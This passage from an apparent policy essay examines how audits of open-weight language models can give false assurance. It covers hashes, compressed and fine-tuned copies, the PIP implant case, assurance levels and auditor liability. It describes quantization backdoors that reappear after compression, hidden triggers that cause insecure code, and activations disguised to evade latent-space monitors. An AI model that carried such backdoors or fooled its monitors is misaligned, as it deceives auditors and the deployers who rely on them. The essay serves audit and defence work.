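Any of these actors needs to know whether the model they have is the one the auditor examined. The usual method is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string (64 characters with the common SHA-256 method) that a standard program calculates from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The auditor should also publish hashes for the tokenizer and configuration files, because changing those can change what the model does.

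Suppose an auditor examines a 70-billion-weight model, stored at 16 bits per weight, and finds that it writes insecure code when a prompt mentions a certain company. The auditor finds no other hidden behaviour. Someone then compresses the model to 4 bits per weight, which cuts it from 140 gigabytes to 35. Someone else fine-tunes the original to write legal letters.

| Copy | Same hash? | Does the insecure-code finding apply? | Does the clean result for everything else apply? |
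|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the audit's limits |
| Same weights saved in another format | No | Yes, once someone confirms that the numbers match | Yes, on the same condition |
| Compressed copy | No | Probably, and a few prompts can check | Not without new tests |
| Fine-tuned version | No | Perhaps, so someone must test again | No |

An auditor who finds a fault can share the prompts that trigger it, so anyone can easily test other copies of the model for it. If the audit finds no faults, there are no such prompts to share, and checking another copy means repeating the whole search.

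Compressing a model rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, and an attacker can exploit the rounding. For example, if the compressed file keeps one decimal place, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker can move a weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 without changing the compressed copy. Egashira and colleagues used this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They trained models to misbehave, then adjusted the weights within these ranges until the full versions behaved normally. The misbehaviour came back when a user compressed the model with a standard method. An auditor who examined only the full version would have given it a clean report, yet many people run only compressed copies, which need much less memory.

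Fine-tuning can add a behaviour the parent model never had. However, the legal-letter model may be easier to audit than its parent was, because several tools require an earlier version of the model and the audited parent can serve as one. The auditor has to know which model the parent is. Fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the parent's, so a platform could often identify the parent by comparing weights, even when the uploader hasn't named it. Merged models are harder because they average the weights of two or more parents, and the auditor would need all of them.

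It is often unclear who is responsible for a modified copy. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models tend to pass through many hands, often in different countries, which gives more people a chance to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to say who is accountable. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Kimi K2, that threshold is about 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 by the same estimate, 500,000 times less. Someone could remove every safeguard in the model and stay far below the threshold.

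### Before or after release

Only an audit before release can prevent people from getting a dangerous model. If the audit finds a problem, the developer can fix it, delay releasing the weights or keep the model closed. CFG proposes tiered release, in which developers open a model further only as they produce evidence that it is safe. NTIA describes a staged version in which people would first use the model through the developer's service, and the developer would release the weights if no serious problem appeared.

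However, the auditor again depends on the developer for access and time. The US framework's 30-day limit would be tight for an internal audit. By the earlier estimate, training a natural language autoencoder for a trillion-parameter model takes about 21,000 chip-hours, or about two weeks on 64 chips, and the auditor would still have to check the tool and use it. The US government reportedly asks for models as close to launch as possible, which reduces the risk that further training will make the results out of date.

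People can audit an open-weight model after its release without a deadline or anyone's permission. These audits may also find more than audits before release, because many people will try different methods on the same weights. But their findings can only change who uses the model and how.

Developers could combine the two. They could give an auditor the final file a month before release, and the auditor could publish its hash with the report on release day. Anyone who downloaded the model could then confirm that it was the audited one, which customers of a closed model can't do, and other researchers could continue the auditor's work. A developer would have to volunteer for this, and each week of delay puts it at a disadvantage when competitors are only a few months apart. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the US, open or closed.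 That would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to wait, but not companies that only give their weights away for free.

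## How an audit result can mislead, and ways to limit the harm

An audit gives false assurance when it leaves people more confident in a model's safety than its evidence justifies. This can happen even when the report is accurate. For example, an auditor might check one file with one tool and find no trigger phrase. The uploader's page then calls the model "independently audited", and a customer takes that to mean it is safe. Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) describes how a weak audit, or one without clear standards, can make harmful or even illegal practices look respectable. They recommend that auditors disclose who they are, what they examined, why, and by what standard.

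### The PIP breast implants

A certificate can stay in force after the product it relates to has changed, as happened with a French maker of breast implants, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). EU law required PIP to have an approved outside body check its quality system. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a different silicone gel from the one in its approved file. More than 300,000 women received implants that PIP made in its last ten years, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying faulty breast implants*. Doctors noticed unusually high rupture rates, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021). French health inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010.

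PIP's records had contained evidence for years that it was using an unapproved gel. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (Cour de cassation, 2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the entries for the approved gel unchanged. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department several times between 2004 and 2009 without following up the mismatch. Staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming, so the courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed it.

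TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP deceived the company through a sophisticated fraud, and that the company's job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. EU law partly supports this. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a body like TÜV Rheinland has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but must act on evidence that a device may not comply. So even a properly issued certificate covered much less than patients probably assumed.

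Some of this applies to AI. A developer who can download an audit tool knows in advance what the inspection will look for, much as PIP's staff did. The decisive evidence against PIP was in its production records, and auditors of open-weight models usually can't see the equivalent records. But there are also differences. PIP could bring the unapproved gel back once the inspectors had left, whereas a hash ties an audit finding to one exact file. TÜV Rheinland checked the process without testing the product, while an auditor of open weights tests the product without checking the process. A chemist could have identified the unapproved gel by testing a few implants, but no laboratory test settles whether a language model has a hidden trigger. The case therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI audits would miss a fault, but it does show that a certificate can stay in force for seven years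 despite a fault it never covered.

### How audits of models can give false assurance

As with PIP, people may read a narrow finding as a general one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error to judge a whole system or company by one part of it. This mistake is easy to make with open-weight models because deployers often run a different version from the one the auditor examined. Egashira and colleagues' models behaved well until they were compressed, which shows that a sound audit of one version can mislead users of another.

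Readers can also assume that a model has no problem because the audit found none, which is a serious mistake when the tool usually fails. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on natural language autoencoders, reports that agents investigating the reward-model exploiter without its training data found the root cause in 12–15% of runs with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one. If an auditor initially thought a hidden motive was 50% likely, one failed run with the autoencoder would lower that estimate only to about 46%. Partial success can mislead even more. The autoencoder that missed the motive because it read a layer too late in the model still revealed individual quirks, so an auditor could have reported those, concluded that the tool was working and stopped there.

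Fluent prose may also mislead people who read an audit. Autoencoder descriptions read like a model thinking aloud, but the source text didn't support most of the claims that Lek and colleagues checked. They tested the descriptions but not their effect on officials who might read them, so the claim that such prose would mislead a regulator is still only an argument.

If all auditors use the same tool, they share its blind spots, and ten clean reports may provide little more evidence than one. Experiments have shown such blind spots in activation oracles. An industry-wide failure is an extrapolation from those results, because auditors don't yet rely on any one internal tool.

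A developer can also train a model to pass a tool it knows. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the concern that someone will reward a model for activations that an autoencoder describes as harmless. They could do this with good intentions, to make the model easier to audit. The commentary includes no experiment, but Bailey, Serrano and colleagues provide some evidence in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024). They showed that attackers can disguise activations from a tool they know. Their attacks often cut the share of harmful requests that a classifier caught from 100% to zero, while about 90% of the attacks still got past the model's safeguards. On a harder task, writing database code, the disguise made the model perform worse. These results don't show that any developer has trained a publicly released model this way.

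An audit badge may also lead people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to auditing AI can be "actively harmful" and that internal audits easily become safety-washing, but it doesn't measure these effects. There is evidence of a related problem with websites. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that sites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, so the seal appealed to sites that needed to look respectable. An audit badge that is easy to get could attract model uploaders for the same reason.

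### False accusations

An audit can also do harm by reporting a fault that isn't there. A developer can't prove that its model has no hidden trigger. If a platform passes warnings on automatically, one wrong flag on a popular model would spread to every fine-tuned version. Deployers might then switch to a worse model, or to a closed one that they can't inspect.

Accusations against Chinese developers need particular care because many readers already expect them to be true. An auditor could easily cite a crosscoder feature labelled "CCP alignment", or an oracle's answers about censored facts, as evidence of sabotage, though neither supports that charge. A fair auditor would run the same test on comparable models from several countries, publish the prompts, and separate findings about the model's behaviour from claims about anyone's intent.

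Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. An auditor of a downloaded model has no contract with the developer, but could still send the developer the prompts and transcripts two weeks before publication and print the developer's reply.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose giving every audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their proposal is for audits of whole companies whose models are at most a year behind the best, which would include the leading open-weight developers. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

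| Level | Length | Access | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full white-box access and any record or person | Collusion, tampered monitoring equipment | Several million a year |
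| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million a year |

In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

An audit of public weights doesn't fit this scale. Its access to the model matches AAL-3, but even an AAL-1 audit is expected to include statements from the company and interviews with key staff. Such an audit would need separate grades for what the auditor learned about the model and about the developer. A level could also become a misleading badge, because it measures how sure the auditor is, not how safe the model is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

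The sample conclusion for AAL-1 gives the length of the evaluation and the access the evaluators had, and says they did not find that the model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That is much better than "passed", but it leaves out how often the same tests catch a model that has this ability. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether the clean result means much.

### Unlike tools, withheld tests and expiry dates

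If a tool catches 60% of some kind of hidden behaviour, three firms that use it will all miss the same 40%. Three tools that each catch 60% and fail for unrelated reasons would together miss only about 6%. Real tools will do worse because their failures overlap, but the failures of a search for memorised text and a reading of activations probably overlap less than those of two oracles. Using several tools also produces more false alarms.

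Withholding some test prompts stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't hide a public tool, and it prevents outsiders from checking the audit. An auditor can publish a hash of the secret prompts with the report and release the prompts later, so that anyone can confirm that nobody changed them.

Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about a company's systems can become misleading within days or weeks, because the systems keep changing. They want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A downloaded file never changes, but people keep learning about the audit tool, so a clean scan should lapse when someone publishes a way to evade the tool. A fault that anyone can reproduce in the file needs no expiry date.

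EU policy on medical devices is moving the other way. Certificates currently last at most five years, and a proposed reform would generally remove the limit while keeping periodic reviews, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*. The reform would also limit unannounced audits, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* notes. When a European Parliament committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026, the TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies that earn money from independent checks, warned that fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

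### Verifiable audit runs

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, promotes evaluations written by the affected community. Her project, Civic AI, also promises a clear public explanation to anyone who challenges a result. A verifiable run would give challengers something to check. In such a run, the auditor publishes hashes of the model and the tool, along with the software versions, the settings, and every input and output. Another person can then confirm that the tool produced those results from that model file.

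Repeating an audit exactly can be difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change one generated word and then everything after it. The checker can instead feed the recorded text back through the same weights and confirm that the activations match to within a small margin. The checker also doesn't need to repeat every result. If an auditor had faked 2% of the results, re-running 150 of them at random would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time.

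A verifiable run proves only that the auditor ran the test as described, not that its result is correct. If an autoencoder wrongly attributes a motive to the model, repeating the run with the same settings will produce the same error.

### Making auditors liable

Courts have reached opposite conclusions about TÜV Rheinland's conduct. In 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence admitted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed provisional payments of €3,000 each, according to its *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). Two years later, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent the question of damages back to a lower court. The appeal judges had held the company responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two French rulings from 2024 that again held the certifier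 could be liable. German courts have dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023).

An auditor's liability can take well over a decade to settle, and it depends on what the law required the auditor to do. AI auditors have no agreed standard yet. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) calls for governments to require audits by professionals who follow established standards under public oversight, which would give courts a standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow best practice.

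These aims are compatible if auditors are liable for their conduct but not for every fault they miss. A paid auditor could be liable for claiming a check it never ran, or for ignoring an obvious warning sign, as the French courts found TÜV Rheinland had. Holding auditors liable for every hidden trigger they missed would mostly drive away careful auditors, since no available tool can show that a model has no triggers.

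### A model report

The example below applies these suggestions. Calder-30B, its developer Fenmoor and all the numbers are fictional.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Files | Full-precision weights, tokenizer and configuration file, with hashes in the annex. The audit doesn't cover compressed copies, fine-tuned copies or Fenmoor's app. |
| Access | All the weights. No earlier version, training data, internal records or staff interviews. |
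| Payment and reply | Three public buyers paid. Fenmoor had two weeks to correct errors of fact, and the annex prints its reply. |
| Established | When a German prompt names a certain power company, the model writes insecure code in 61 of 200 answers, compared with 22 of 200 without the name. The annex contains the prompts. |
| Not established | Why this happens, or whether anyone intended it. |
| Searched for and not found | A fixed phrase that triggers a fixed output. On altered copies of Calder-30B, the scanner caught 84 of 100 such triggers. It wrongly flagged 2 of 100 clean copies, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 7%. |
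| Poorly covered | Triggers defined by a topic. The scanner caught 3 of 40, so its clean result is almost no evidence against them. |
| Unconfirmed | An activation oracle mentioned testing in 9 of 50 transcripts, and in 7 of 50 when it received another model's activations. The auditor draws no conclusion. |
| Not examined | Cyberattack skills, political bias, resistance to harmful fine-tuning. |
| Expiry | The clean scan lapses on July 12, 2027, or earlier if someone publishes a way to evade the scanner. |
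| Conclusion | The audit found one reproducible fault. It doesn't show that Calder-30B is free of others. |

The report gives no overall score because readers would remember the score and forget its limits. The detection rates come from triggers that the auditor planted, and real triggers may be harder to find.

### When an imperfect audit is worse than none

A weak audit is usually better than none if it finds a fault that anyone can reproduce, though publishing the trigger also helps attackers. Whether aweak audit that finds no faults is better than none depends on how people act on the result.

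Suppose deployers' own precautions, such as limiting what a model can access, stop half of all hidden faults from doing harm. Suppose also that an audit catches 20% of the faults, and deployers reject any model it flags. The share of faults that do harm then falls from 50% to 40% if all deployers keep their precautions, but rises to 80% if they all drop them after a clean report.

More generally, let c be the share of faults that precautions stop, d the share that the audit catches, and s the share of deployers who drop their precautions after a clean report. The audit does more harm than good when

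s > d(1 − c) / (c(1 − d))

With the numbers above, the audit does net harm once more than 25% of deployers relax. If it caught 40% of faults, that threshold would rise to two thirds, and an audit that caught at least half would do no net harm even if every deployer relaxed. The formula assumes that audits and precautions catch unrelated faults and that false alarms do no harm. Dropping either assumption makes the audit look worse.

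A weak audit can also do more harm than good if developers can choose the most lenient auditor, or if lawmakers accept it in place of a stronger rule. PIP could not sell its implants without a certificate, so the certificate also made them look as though someone had checked them.

Nobody knows what share of deployers would do less testing after a clean audit report. A platform could estimate this by showing audit results to a random half of the companies that download a model, then asking all of them what testing they did before using it.
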